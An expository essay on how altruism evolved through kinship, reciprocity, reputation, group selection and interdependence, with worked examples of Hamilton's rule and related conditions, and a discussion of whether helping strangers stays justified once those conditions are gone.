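# The Evolutionary Origins of Altruism and Whether It Outlasts Them

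## Altruism, its causes, and two questions about its persistence

Altruism is help that leaves the helper worse off in some way. Biologists and philosophers use the word differently. Since the 1960s, evolutionary biologists have had good explanations of how such help could arise. Those explanations depend on conditions in which helpers lived near their relatives, met the same partners repeatedly, and needed one another to survive. Many people now live in quite different conditions and still help. It is unclear how long that can last, and whether anyone has a reason to keep helping is a separate question.

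The philosopher William FitzPatrick gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Evolution of Altruism*. A woman receives a letter from UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, asking for money for health and nutrition programmes in Darfur, and she sends a cheque. Suppose also that she tells nobody. The children are not her relatives, they will never meet her, and no neighbour will think better of her for giving. One could explain her donation by human evolutionary history, by what she felt as she read the letter, or by the children's hunger, which is probably the explanation she would give herself. One could also ask whether she was right to treat the hunger of strangers as a reason to give away her money, and even with a complete causal history of the donation, that question might remain open.

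### Biological and psychological altruism

Biological altruism is behaviour that lowers the actor's expected reproduction and raises another's, whatever the motive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*, the extreme case is sterile worker ants, which leave no offspring and spend their lives tending the queen's. In the Serious Science interview *Philosopher Jonathan Birch on altruism in amoebas, Hamilton’s rule*, Birch describes ants that seal their nest from the outside, cannot get back in, and die of cold overnight while the colony survives. He points out that this behaviour does not show whether the ants feel any concern for the others.

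Whether an act is biologically altruistic depends on how it affects the actor's reproduction over its whole life. A vampire bat dies if it goes without food for more than a couple of days, and bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for groupmates that have not. This looks like a sacrifice on the night, but if the recipient later returns the meal, the donor may benefit overall, in which case the sharing was not altruistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry accepts this consequence but acknowledges two drawbacks: lifetime reproduction is very hard to estimate, and most models of "reciprocal altruism" are misnamed. An act that gives the actor ten extra offspring and its partner twenty is another borderline case. Some biologists call this weak altruism because the actor gains less than its partner, but it does not count under the standard definition because the actor still has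 more offspring than it would otherwise have had.

Psychological altruism is wanting another's good for its own sake, whatever the effect on reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* explains "for its own sake" with an example. Someone wants an espresso, believes that the best place to get one is on Main Street, and so wants to go to Main Street. The desire to go there is instrumental, since it exists only because of the desire for coffee. Not every desire can be instrumental, or the chain of desires would never end. The desires at which it ends are a person's *ultimate* desires. The donor is a psychological altruist if she has an ultimate desire for the children's welfare, but not if she wants them fed only so that she can stop feeling guilty.

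Thomas Hobbes thought that every such chain of motives ended in self-interest: "No man giveth but with intention of good to himself." Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argued the opposite. They thought experiments on empathy gave impressive support to the claim that feeling for someone in need produces a motive aimed at that person's benefit. Both sides may be wrong. A man bent on revenge may want his enemy harmed even at a loss to himself, which is neither self-interest nor concern for another's good. The definition does not depend on how this dispute is resolved.

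The ants show that biological altruism can occur without the psychological kind. A mother who loves her children for their own sake is a psychological altruist, but helping them typically increases her own reproductive success, so her care is not a biological sacrifice. Adoption seems to combine both kinds of altruism. People who adopt instead of having children of their own reduce their reproduction, usually for an unrelated child, and stand to gain little in return. The cheque to Darfur may have no effect on the donor's reproduction at all.

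### Selection, and the difference between a cause and a motive

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit those differences, and that the differences affect how many offspring individuals leave. When a gene variant leads its carriers to out-reproduce the carriers of rival variants, it becomes more common in the next generation, and so does the trait it promotes. *Fitness* is expected reproductive success relative to others in the population, so a healthy animal killed young by lightning was still fit. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (Yong, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines an *adaptation* as an inherited trait that develops reliably and persisted because, when it evolved, it solved some problem of survival or reproduction better than the alternatives did. An adaptation need not solve any problem now.

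Not every product of evolution is an adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* describes the possibility that the human capacity for moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence. On this view, selection favoured clever and reflective creatures, who then began to make moral judgements.

A vervet monkey that gives an alarm call draws the predator's attention to itself, while a silent neighbour hears the warning without taking that risk. Other things being equal, silent monkeys should leave more offspring and calling should die out. Calling and other altruistic behaviour can survive if the benefits fall often enough on animals that carry the same gene, as relatives tend to. Hamilton's rule states how large the benefit must be for a given cost and degree of relatedness.

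Evolutionary explanations of helping don't describe what the helper wants. The biologist Ernst Mayr illustrated this with a warbler that left his New Hampshire porch for the south one August night. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* explains his view that the bird migrated because ancestors with the same heritable behaviour had reproduced successfully, which doesn't require the bird to have had the goal of reproducing, or any goal. Mayr called such explanations "ultimate" and explanations of how the mechanism works "proximate". The word "ultimate" is confusing here, because an "ultimate desire" is a motive that a person has now, while an "ultimate explanation" concerns what happened to her ancestors. According to Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen’s four questions*, Mayr later recommended "evolutionary" instead. The simplest terms are the *evolved cause* of a disposition and the *present motive*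 of the person who has it.

In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen split each half of Mayr's distinction into two questions, and the resulting four apply reasonably well to the donor. To explain how her concern works now, we can study what happens in her as she reads the letter and how she became someone moved by such letters. To explain how it evolved, we can trace what earlier forms her capacity for concern took and how differences in concern affected the reproduction of those who had them. These explanations are compatible, so finding that concern for children once raised fitness doesn't show that she is secretly after fitness.

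People sometimes mistake an evolutionary explanation of altruism for evidence of selfish motives. The biologist Michael Ghiselin wrote in 1974, "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, whose 1998 book *Unto Others* is the standard treatment, have a good reply: anyone who calls behaviour "really selfish" whenever it spread by benefiting relatives is reserving the word "altruistic" for behaviour that could not evolve. Selection may well have favoured sincere concern, since parents who truly care about their children plausibly look after them better than parents who pretend to, and so leave more descendants.

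Not everyone agrees that the source of a desire can be set aside so cleanly. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz look at the process that produced the desire, in a 2019 proposal described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on empirical work. If someone wants others to do well for their own sake, but acquired that desire because having it brought her rewards, Piccinini and Schulz see a taint of egoism. They call the result "non-classical" altruism, but still count it as altruism.

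### The original context, and mismatch

The conditions under which a disposition was selected are its *original context*. For human altruism the usual reconstruction has four parts.

Relatives lived nearby, so even animals that could not recognise their kin mostly helped family when they helped whoever was close. Cuckoos exploit this rule by putting their young in the nests of other birds, which feed the young they find there. Individuals in small groups were also likely to meet again, which is necessary for favours to be returned. They were interdependent too, meaning that one individual's fitness depended on another's survival, and in such cases keeping the other alive can benefit the helper even if the help is never returned. Finally, everyone was vulnerable and mortal, so help could make the difference to survival, as when a donated meal saves a bat from starving. The philosopher Philip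 Kitcher's account of human morality, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, begins with ancestors who lived much as chimpanzees and bonobos do, among whom the weak, or those who had just left their mothers' care, competed better for resources by banding together.

Yong and colleagues describe ancestral humans as nomadic hunter-gatherers in small, kin-based groups and contrast them with people in cities of hundreds of thousands of strangers. The broad contrast is hard to doubt, but the details are less certain because nobody can observe the ancestral groups. Researchers usually study small subsistence societies instead, and *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility* (2023) warns that these societies are not themselves ancestral, only the best available proxy. FitzPatrick calls the whole area largely speculative, because a model of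 how altruistic feeling *could* have evolved falls well short of showing that it did evolve that way.

Dispositions can persist after the conditions that favoured them have changed, and the taste for sugar is the standard example. When food was scarce and sweetness was a sign of ripe fruit, an urge to eat sweet things at once was useful. Now that sweets are cheap and plentiful, the same urge contributes to metabolic and heart disease. This is an example of *mismatch*, a difference between original and present conditions that makes an evolved disposition produce effects it was not selected for. Definitions vary slightly. Manus (2018), in *Evolutionary mismatch*, defines it in terms of genes, as when variants that were once adaptive are no longer favoured in a new environment.

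A trait can be a mismatch without harming the person who has it, and FitzPatrick suggests that the cheque to Darfur might be an example. If our ancestors had little friendly contact with outsiders, a fairly undiscriminating concern for anyone in need would mostly have benefited relatives and people able to repay, and would have been less burdensome than a more selective mechanism. The same concern now extends to children on another continent. He compares it with the taste for fatty food, but adds that this "misfiring" has happier results. He offers this only as a possibility. The donor's concern might equally come from values she reached by reflection, or from some mixture of the two. In any case, her concern would be "misfiring" only by the standard of reproduction, which she has no obvious reason to adopt.

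### Persistence and justification

Two questions about altruism outside its original context are easy to confuse. The question of *persistence* is whether altruistic behaviour continues when that context is gone. The question of *justification* is whether there is still reason to act on the altruistic disposition.

Whether altruism persists is an empirical question on two time scales. The first is a single life, in which people's concern for others may or may not fade once it stops benefiting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in its discussion of egoism, describes a soldier who wants to save others, but who came to want this only because saving others was once connected with his own welfare. His desire is still a desire to save them. An egoist would have to show that such desires soon lapse when the connection breaks, and according to the entry, no one has produced evidence that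 they do. The second time scale is many generations, over which a disposition can be stable in everyone who has it and still become rarer if those people leave fewer descendants.

Justification is a normative matter, concerning what people ought to do or have reason to do. The questions of whether a trait will persist and whether it is justified can therefore have different answers. The taste for sugar has persisted, but people don't take that as a reason to eat more of it. If concern for strangers died out over the next thousand generations, that alone would not show that strangers' suffering had stopped being a reason to help them.

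David Hume gave the classic warning about such arguments in the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). He remarked that writers on morals begin with statements about what *is* the case and then switch, without explanation, to what *ought* to be. Since an "ought" expresses something new, he thought, they owe a reason for the step. The usual lesson is that factual premises alone do not entail a conclusion about what anyone should do. People have still tried to draw such conclusions from biology, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions appeals to evolution in defence of free-market capitalism and of male-dominated societies. It is less often noticed that the sceptic also moves from *is* to *ought* in arguing that selection favoured helping only among creatures who needed one another, that we do not need these strangers, and that we therefore have no reason to help them.

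Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" does not answer the question of justification, because someone can always supply the missing moral premise. If people owe help only to those whose cooperation they need, then a donor who does not need the cooperation of hungry children in Darfur owes them nothing. But if suffering gives a reason to anyone who can easily relieve it, she has a reason to send them a cheque she can afford. Both arguments combine a moral premise with facts, so both are consistent with Hume's point, which offers no guidance on which premise to accept.

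A second warning is against the *genetic fallacy*, the mistake of judging a belief false, or a practice worthless, merely because of how it arose. "Genetic" here refers to genesis, not genes. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. That is no reason to reject the structure, which chemists accept for other reasons. Likewise, the fact that selection produced concern for others proves neither that the concern is misplaced nor that it is sound.

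But the fallacy lies in the word "merely", and origins sometimes do matter. In *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, FitzPatrick (2017) contrasts someone who believes that there are infinitely many prime numbers because she has followed Euclid's proof with someone who believes a thing because a hypnotist caused him to. The hypnotist's subject may be right, but once he learns where the belief came from, he should be less sure of it unless he has other support for it. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that selection gave us our moral beliefs in something like the way the hypnotist gave him his. FitzPatrick, a moral realist (he thinks that some moral truths hold whatever anyone's attitudes are), answers that people may also come to recognise good reasons through reflection, much as they do in mathematics, and that the science alone cannot establish which account is correct. That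 seems right, though it means that realists also need further arguments for their account.

Origins can also matter in a simpler way, when the circumstances that produced a rule are what justify it. In a wartime blackout, people cover their windows because bombers steer by the lights. Someone who says in peacetime that there is no longer any reason to do so commits no fallacy, since the danger both caused the rule and justified it. Altruism is similar if mutual need was what gave people a claim on one another, and in that case the cheque to Darfur needs some other defence. But if mutual need only allowed helpers to multiply, the reasons for helping still hold after it disappears.

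## How kinship and repeated dealings make costly help pay

Suppose a helper gives up 1 unit of fitness, perhaps one surviving offspring, and the recipient gains 3. The two animals together gain 2, but in a population that mixes at random, a gene for such help will still die out, as the vervet's alarm call would, because carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to receive the benefit. Kinship, repeated meetings, reputation, and the division of a population into groups can each bring more of the benefit to carriers, and in each case a short formula gives how much is enough.

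### Hamilton's rule

The biologist William Hamilton worked out the case of kinship in 1964. His rule follows in a few steps from a simplified population in which each animal carries either a gene for helping or a rival gene for not helping. Let p be the proportion of animals with the helping gene, and put every animal next to one relative, whom it helps if it has the gene. With probability r the two relatives carry the same variant because both inherited it from a common ancestor. Otherwise the relative is, as far as this gene goes, a random member of the population. A carrier's relative therefore has the helping gene with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a non-carrier's relative has it with probability (1 − r)p. With b for the benefit and c for the cost, the average gains are:

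- carrier: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c
- non-carrier: b(1 − r)p

Subtracting the second from the first leaves rb − c. Carriers out-reproduce non-carriers whenever rb > c, which is Hamilton's rule. Because p cancels out, the rule is the same whether the gene is rare or common.

Selection favors helping a full sibling, whose relatedness is 0.5, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1. It does not favor helping a single first cousin, because 0.125 × 3 is only 0.375. With these costs and benefits, relatedness must be above one third for selection to favor helping one relative. J. B. S. Haldane had the idea before Hamilton. Nowak (2006), in *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, quotes his remark that he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins, which are the break-even numbers for the loss of one life. Benefits to several cousins can also add up. If a monkey's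 alarm call costs it 1 and gives 3 to each of three cousins, the weighted benefit is 1.125, so selection favors calling.

The rule also covers workers that never breed. *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* (Liao, Rong and Queller, 2015) restates Hamilton's reasoning that a gene for giving up reproduction can spread if it takes effect in only some of its carriers and makes them help relatives enough. A honeybee worker is more closely related to a full sister (0.75) than she would be to a daughter (0.5), which may have made it easier for sterility to evolve in bees, ants and wasps. This asymmetry can't be essential, since termites lack it and also have sterile workers.

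The derivation above credits carriers with the help they receive. Hamilton instead credited each animal with the effects of its own behaviour, so that a helper loses c and gains b weighted by r, and left out the effects of its neighbours' behaviour. He called this total *inclusive fitness*. Either method gives rb − c, but combining them gives the wrong answer. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, illustrate the error with animals that delay breeding to help raise a relative's young and later receive help with their own. That later help should be credited only to the animals that give it. In the running example, someone who counted both would credit a half-sibling (r = 0.25) with 0.75 for help given and 0.75 for help received, and would wrongly conclude that selection favours helping half-siblings.

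Fromhage and colleagues have recently proposed deliberately counting both, under the name "folk inclusive fitness". They think that Hamilton's measure removes every effect of an animal's social surroundings and so cannot explain, for example, sterile termite workers. Wild and West reply that Hamilton removed only the effects peculiar to one individual's surroundings and kept the help that everyone in the population receives on average. In Wild and West's examples, Hamilton's version agrees with a full genetic model, while Fromhage and colleagues' reading of it does not. This is good evidence that the objection rests on a misreading.

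### Kin cues and competition among kin

An animal cannot inspect its neighbour's genes, so selection has to work through cues of relatedness. Some cues are physical. According to *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, related rodents adjust how much they help and fight each other even when they grew up apart, presumably by smell or appearance, and people can identify kin from physical cues at rates above chance. Other cues come from shared history, such as living in the same place or having been together from an early age. *Family ties* describes a consensus that humans and other primates rely mainly on cues of association, with the mother as the reference point. For example, an infant in my mother's care is probably my sibling.

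These cues are accurate only where children who grow up together are usually relatives. In patchwork families, where step-siblings and half-siblings share a home, living together influences sibling relations more than genetic relatedness does. The kind of concern that evolved for siblings can therefore form between unrelated people. Hamilton's rule explains why this concern spread among our ancestors, but who benefits from it now depends on the cues.

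Living near relatives also has a drawback, because neighbours compete for the same food and nesting sites. Suppose a sibling gains 3 offspring through my help and I lose 1, in a place that can support no extra young. The 2 additional offspring must then displace 2 others. If the displaced young belong to strangers, the result is still 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in favour of helping. If they belong to my other siblings, I also lose 2 × 0.5 = 1, and the total falls to −0.5. *Kin selection of time travel* reports the theorist Peter Taylor's finding that, in the simplest model, animals that stay close to home are more closely related to their neighbours but also compete more with them, and the two effects cancel exactly, so staying near family does nothing to favour altruism. This result depends on Taylor's assumptions. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists several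 conditions that can prevent the cancellation, including groups that can grow, empty sites nearby, and relatives that move away together.

### A test with simulated robots

Hamilton's rule is hard to test in the wild because costs and benefits are hard to measure. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, wrote that it had rarely been tested, and hardly ever in vertebrates that help to raise others' young. They used a long-term study of the birds to show that helping is costly because it reduces the helpers' survival.

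Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided the problem by setting the costs and benefits themselves. They simulated groups of eight small wheeled robots that searched an arena for eight food items and pushed them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep a reward worth c or give it up, in which case the other seven shared a reward worth b. Thirty-three genes set the connections in each robot's neural network, which controlled its wheels and whether it shared. None of them was a gene for altruism, and all started with random values.

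Each population had 200 groups, and robots with higher fitness were more likely to pass on their genes. The researchers varied relatedness by copying genomes. They filled each group with eight copies of one genome for a relatedness of 1, distributed 1,600 different robots at random for 0, and mixed copies of two or three genomes in different proportions for roughly 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. They paired each of these five levels with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran each of the 25 combinations in 20 separate populations for 500 generations.

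Sharing became common wherever r was greater than c/b and rare wherever it was smaller. When c/b was 0.01, robots shared nearly everything in all the groups with any relatedness and almost nothing in groups of non-relatives. Where r equalled c/b, selection should favour neither sharing nor withholding. Sharing in those groups stayed near its starting level of one half on average but varied widely between populations, as expected if only chance was at work. When c/b is one third, as in the running example, the rule predicts sharing in groups with a relatedness of 0.5 and none in groups with 0.25.

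Derivations of Hamilton's rule often assume that each mutation has a small effect. The rule's success in this experiment is more impressive because many mutations had large effects. In the two treatments that Waibel and colleagues examined closely, 40 and 44 per cent of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. But the value of a shared item never depended on how many other robots were sharing. In nature it often does, which is one reason field biologists struggle to estimate b. The experiment shows that the rule works when b and c are fixed and known, but not how often real animals come close to those conditions.

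### Repeated dealings

People and some animals also help non-relatives. For them r is zero, and our example becomes a *Prisoner's Dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Each of two animals decides whether to give up 1 so that the other gains 3. The table shows the first animal's result.

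| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| It helps | 2 | −1 |
| It refuses | 3 | 0 |

Refusing is better by 1 in both columns. Refusers therefore take over in a population that mixes at random, and average fitness falls from 2 to 0.

Robert Trivers saw that helping can benefit the helper if the same two animals meet again. His paper *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism* (1971) offered a model in which selection works against cheats, animals that take help and do not return it. He expected to find such exchanges among long-lived animals that stay in small, stable groups and depend on one another. He thought selection had given humans a set of feelings that regulate these exchanges. Gratitude prompts people to return help, guilt discourages cheating, and moral anger makes cheating worse for the cheat. Help that is returned in this way, like the vampire bats' shared meals, is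 not biologically altruistic, but a person moved by gratitude may still be a psychological altruist.

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, then invited people to submit strategies for the repeated game and played them against one another by computer. The simplest entry, *tit for tat*, won both of his tournaments. It helps at the first meeting and afterwards copies what its partner did last time. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod and Hamilton (1981) used the tournaments and a mathematical model to argue that reciprocity can get started among non-cooperators, do well among many other strategies, and resist invasion once established.

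The condition for resisting invasion takes only a few lines to derive. Let w be the probability, after each meeting, that the same two will meet again. The expected number of meetings is then 1/(1 − w). Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time and earn (b − c)/(1 − w) each. An animal that never helps gets b from a tit-for-tat partner once, and nothing afterwards. Tit for tat does better when

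(b − c)/(1 − w) > b,

and multiplying both sides by (1 − w) and simplifying gives w > c/b. In the example, w must exceed one third. At exactly one third the expected number of meetings is 1.5, and mutual help earns 2 × 1.5 = 3, the same as one successful cheat. If w is 0.9, a pair can expect ten meetings, and each partner earns 20.

This is the condition for cooperation to survive where almost everyone already cooperates. A lone tit-for-tat player among refusers loses 1 to each new partner and gains nothing, so a population of refusers is stable too. Nowak gives two stricter conditions that bear on how cooperation begins. In our example, w has to exceed one half for tit for tat to do better than refusal when the population is evenly divided. It has to exceed 0.6 for a single tit-for-tat player in a large but finite population of refusers to have a better chance of taking over than a mutation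 with no effect, assuming that selection is weak. So reciprocity can survive in conditions where it could not have arisen. If a population established it when w was 0.7 and w later fell to 0.4, selection would still protect it, but not if w fell below one third.

Mistakes are another problem. If one of two tit-for-tat players accidentally fails to help, the other retaliates, and the two can go on retaliating for a long time. A more generous version forgives a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, which here is two times in three. Another successful strategy, "win-stay, lose-shift", repeats its last move if the result was good and otherwise does the opposite.

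Some animals seem to keep track of who helped them. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe an experiment by Krams and colleagues with 32 pairs of flycatchers, small birds that gather to drive owls away from their nests. Each pair could join neighbours who had helped them earlier in attacking an owl, or join neighbours who had not. Thirty pairs joined those who had helped them, two stayed at home, and none joined the others.

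Reciprocity may nevertheless be uncommon outside our species, as the title of *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* implies. The simulations began with robots that could perceive their surroundings but had no memory. Robots that always worked with a copy of themselves evolved to help often. In all ten runs, those that worked with random partners evolved to help less than they would have by accident. Robots without memory can't base their help on a partner's past behaviour, however often they meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Kitcher has a similar worry that our own ancestors may not have faced repeated two-sided dilemmas often enough for the standard models to apply. Reciprocity does matter among people now. *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games* summarises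 studies in which kinship predicts who helps whom, but people's networks of cooperation extend well beyond their kin.

### Reputation

A helper may never meet the recipient again and still gain if others hear about the help. This is called indirect reciprocity. Nowak compares the change from direct to indirect reciprocity to the invention of money, with reputation as the currency. Suppose cooperators help everyone except those they know to be refusers, and q is the probability of knowing a partner's reputation. In a population of cooperators, each earns b − c from an encounter. A refuser gets b only when its partner does not know its reputation, so it earns b(1 − q) on average. Cooperation resists invasion when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is again one third. If q were 0.2, a refuser would earn 2.4 and a cooperator only 2.

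The system also works only if members of the group agree on what earns a good reputation. If they condemned every refusal, anyone who turned away a known cheat would look like a cheat. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, found that selection in their model led to a norm that avoids this problem. Under it, people earn a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation or refusing those with a bad one, and a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Such a norm needs observers and a lot of gossip. Nowak thinks that only humans use the reputation system in its full complexity, and that the demands of keeping track of it helped shape human language and intelligence.

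### Selection between groups

Charles Darwin suggested that groups whose members help one another might outcompete groups whose members don't. But altruists do worse than others inside every group. Their share of the whole population can still rise. Suppose one group of ten has eight altruists and another group of ten has two. Without altruism, every animal would have 2 offspring. Each altruist gives up 1 offspring to produce a benefit of 3, which its whole group, itself included, shares equally.

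In the first group altruists average 3.4 offspring and the others 4.4, and in the second the averages are 1.6 and 2.6. The altruists' share drops from 80 to 76 per cent in the first group and from 20 to 13 per cent in the second. But the first group has 36 offspring and the second only 24, so altruists rise from 50 to nearly 51 per cent of the whole population. This can't continue if the two groups stay separate, because the altruists' share keeps falling in both. Groups have to split, die out, or mix and form again with uneven shares of altruists. In Nowak's model, groups that grow large enough divide, and each division eliminates another group. Altruism can then evolve if b/c > 1 + n/m, where n is the maximum size of a group and m is the number of groups. If b is 3, c is 1 and groups have up to 20 members, there must be more than ten groups.

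Hamilton's rule gives the same result for the two groups of ten. The average altruist lives in a group that is 68 per cent altruist, and the average non-altruist in one that is 32 per cent altruist. The difference, 0.36, is relatedness in the statistical sense used by the rule, even if no two members belong to the same family. Multiplying it by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, slightly more than the cost of 1. In cases like this, kin selection and group selection are mathematically equivalent.

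It is less clear how far the agreement extends, and a quarrel about the mathematics has made this harder to judge. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson, once a main advocate of inclusive fitness theory, published an article in *Nature* questioning the theory's value. Woodford (2019), in *Evaluating inclusive fitness*, records that 137 biologists signed one of the replies. Nowak and Allen (2015), in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant*, still maintained that the theory is of limited value for understanding social behaviour and accused its defenders of dubious mathematics. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015), in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, left the question of exact equivalence to theoreticians but argued that the 2010 model doesn't refute kin selection. They said Nowak and Allen now claimed only that other factors decide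 which species evolve sterile workers when relatedness is high and constant, which they said follows easily from Hamilton's rule. The quarrel is mostly about which method of accounting is general and useful, and neither side needs to deny that help evolves more easily when its benefits go to those who carry the same genes.

Competition between groups may also have favoured hostility to outsiders. *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) simulated 20 groups of foragers, each with 26 adults of one generation. Individuals were either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of other groups or hostile to them (*parochial*). Altruists helped their whole group at a loss to themselves. Tolerant individuals gained from peaceful dealings with outsiders. Only parochial altruists fought, and a group with more fighters than its opponent was more likely to win and to fill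 the losers' territory with its own offspring. Group size was otherwise fixed, so altruists had no room to expand in peacetime, and local competition cancelled the group benefits of altruism much as in Taylor's model.

In the simulations, altruism and hostility could spread only together. The populations spent most of their time in one of two conditions. In the first, about 15 per cent of individuals were altruists, about 15 per cent were parochial, and conflict was uncommon. In the second, both figures were about 85 per cent, and three quarters of the dealings between groups were hostile. War then killed 3.6 per cent of the population in each generation, less than a third of one estimate for early humans, which was based on archaeology and studies of recent foragers. Increasing group size and migration made the groups more alike, so parochial altruists became rarer.

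The model shows that kindness within groups and hostility between them could have evolved together. Choi and Bowles say that nobody has found the genes it assumes, and that teaching and experience can redirect or override people's hostility to outsiders. The historical evidence is not strong either. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* describes the evidence that the two traits occur together as mixed. *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees* mentions rival explanations of human cooperation that begin with shared childcare or the demands of foraging.

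### What the conditions require

With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the conditions are as follows.

| Source of selection for helping | Condition | In the example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | rb > c | r above 1/3 | Living among non-relatives, or relatives who gain only at other relatives' expense |
| Direct reciprocity | w > c/b | w above 1/3 | Single meetings, or partners who cannot remember or repay |
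| Indirect reciprocity | q > c/b | q above 1/3 | Anonymity, or no agreed standard of good conduct |
| Group selection | b/c > 1 + n/m | n less than 2m | A few large groups, or enough mixing to make groups alike |

A change in the costs or benefits can matter as much as a move to the city. If the recipient is well fed and the same help is worth only 1 to it, c/b is 1, and selection would not favour the help even between identical twins. Choi and Bowles make this point about an experiment in Papua New Guinea in which a gift was worth as much to the recipient as it cost the giver. Help is much easier to sustain when it costs the giver little. At a cost of 0.1 and a benefit of 3, relatedness only has to exceed one thirtieth, and cousins are well above that.

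When a woman sends money to Darfur and tells nobody, her relatedness to the recipients (r), the chance that they will meet again (w) and the chance that others will learn of her giving (q) are all close to zero, so neither kinship nor reciprocity now produces selection for this kind of giving. Selection will act against it only if givers have fewer children as a result, and the disposition may then decline, as cooperation has in some microbes. None of the four conditions covers interdependence, which the biologist Gilbert Roberts modeled by replacing relatedness in Hamilton's rule with the helper's stake in the recipient.

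## How mutual need gives weak and mortal creatures a stake in one another

Roberts published his model in 2005. In it, selection favours help when

sb > c,

where s is the helper's stake in the recipient, the amount by which the helper's own expected reproduction rises for each unit that the recipient gains. If one animal pays 1 to give another 3, its stake must exceed one third. With a stake of 0.5 it gets back 1.5 and ends up 0.5 ahead, even if the two are unrelated and the recipient never repays the favour.

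The helper benefits from what the recipient does for itself. Tomasello, Melis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Key Steps in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, give the example of a hunter who helps his partner repair a broken spear. The helper eats better because his partner keeps hunting with him, and the partner hunts because he is hungry too. The recipient need not know about the help. Barclay (2025), in *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation*, describes a tree whose leaves shade the animals beneath it. Those animals benefit from protecting the tree, which cannot detect their help and would grow leaves anyway.

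Like a returned favour, such help is not biologically altruistic, though the helper may still feel real concern for its partner. Stakes can also be negative. *Understanding cooperation through fitness interdependence* (Aktipis, Cronk and colleagues, 2018) counts any influence that organisms have on each other's success in replicating their genes as interdependence. This includes a predator and its prey, where what is good for one is bad for the other. The woman who sends money to Darfur has roughly zero stake in the children she feeds.

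### The banker's paradox

An existing partnership can give each partner a stake in the other's survival. In the tit-for-tat example, partners with a 0.9 chance of meeting again could each expect to earn 20. If one is about to die and the other can certainly save it, then in Barclay's model a rescue is worthwhile if the rescuer loses less than (b − c)/(1 − w), which is also 20. This holds even if nobody sees the rescue, because the rescuer benefits from having the partner alive to cooperate.

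Help may fail, and the helper may be able to find another partner. Barclay therefore multiplies the value of the partnership by the increase in the partner's chance of survival and by the chance that no replacement is available. If the partnership is worth 20, a month of nursing raises the sick partner's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, and nobody could replace her, selection favours nursing her at any cost below 10. If a replacement is available nine times in ten, the limit drops to 1.

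*Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) compares people in serious trouble to borrowers. People complain that bankers lend only to those who don't need money, but those who need it most are the least likely to repay it. An injured hunter-gatherer is a bad risk in the same way. She may die, stay disabled or leave the group, and her helpers would then get nothing back for the food and time they gave her. Selection could therefore favour deserting people when they most need help. This applies to someone who needs months of nursing that may not work, but not to every emergency. Holding out a branch to a drowning companion takes little effort and restores her completely, so she may be more worth helping than someone on dry land.

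Tooby and Cosmides' solution is that people become hard to replace. Suppose one member of a camp brings in a lot of food, as several others could, while another brings in less but is the only one who speaks the neighbours' language. If both fall ill, the others have more reason to nurse the interpreter. Tooby and Cosmides predict that people will want recognition for their distinctive qualities, cultivate skills that those around them lack, and resent newcomers with the same skills. These tendencies sound familiar, but they knew of no experiments that specifically tested them.

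Two people's stakes in each other can also reinforce one another. If I am irreplaceable to you, you have a strong interest in keeping me alive. That makes you valuable to me, so I acquire a stake in you. Tooby and Cosmides think strong friendships can grow this way from small beginnings. It is hard to know who one's real friends are, though, because a casual partner and a devoted one behave much alike when nothing is wrong. This may be why people remember for years who helped them in a crisis, and why a friend who insists on repaying a favour at once can seem to be backing away from the friendship.

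A stake in a partner's survival gives a creature reason to help only if help can improve the partner's chances. Mortality can therefore create this reason or remove it. Help cannot improve the survival of a partner that nothing can harm, or of one that will soon die even with help. The stake matters most when a partner is in danger and help can still make a difference.

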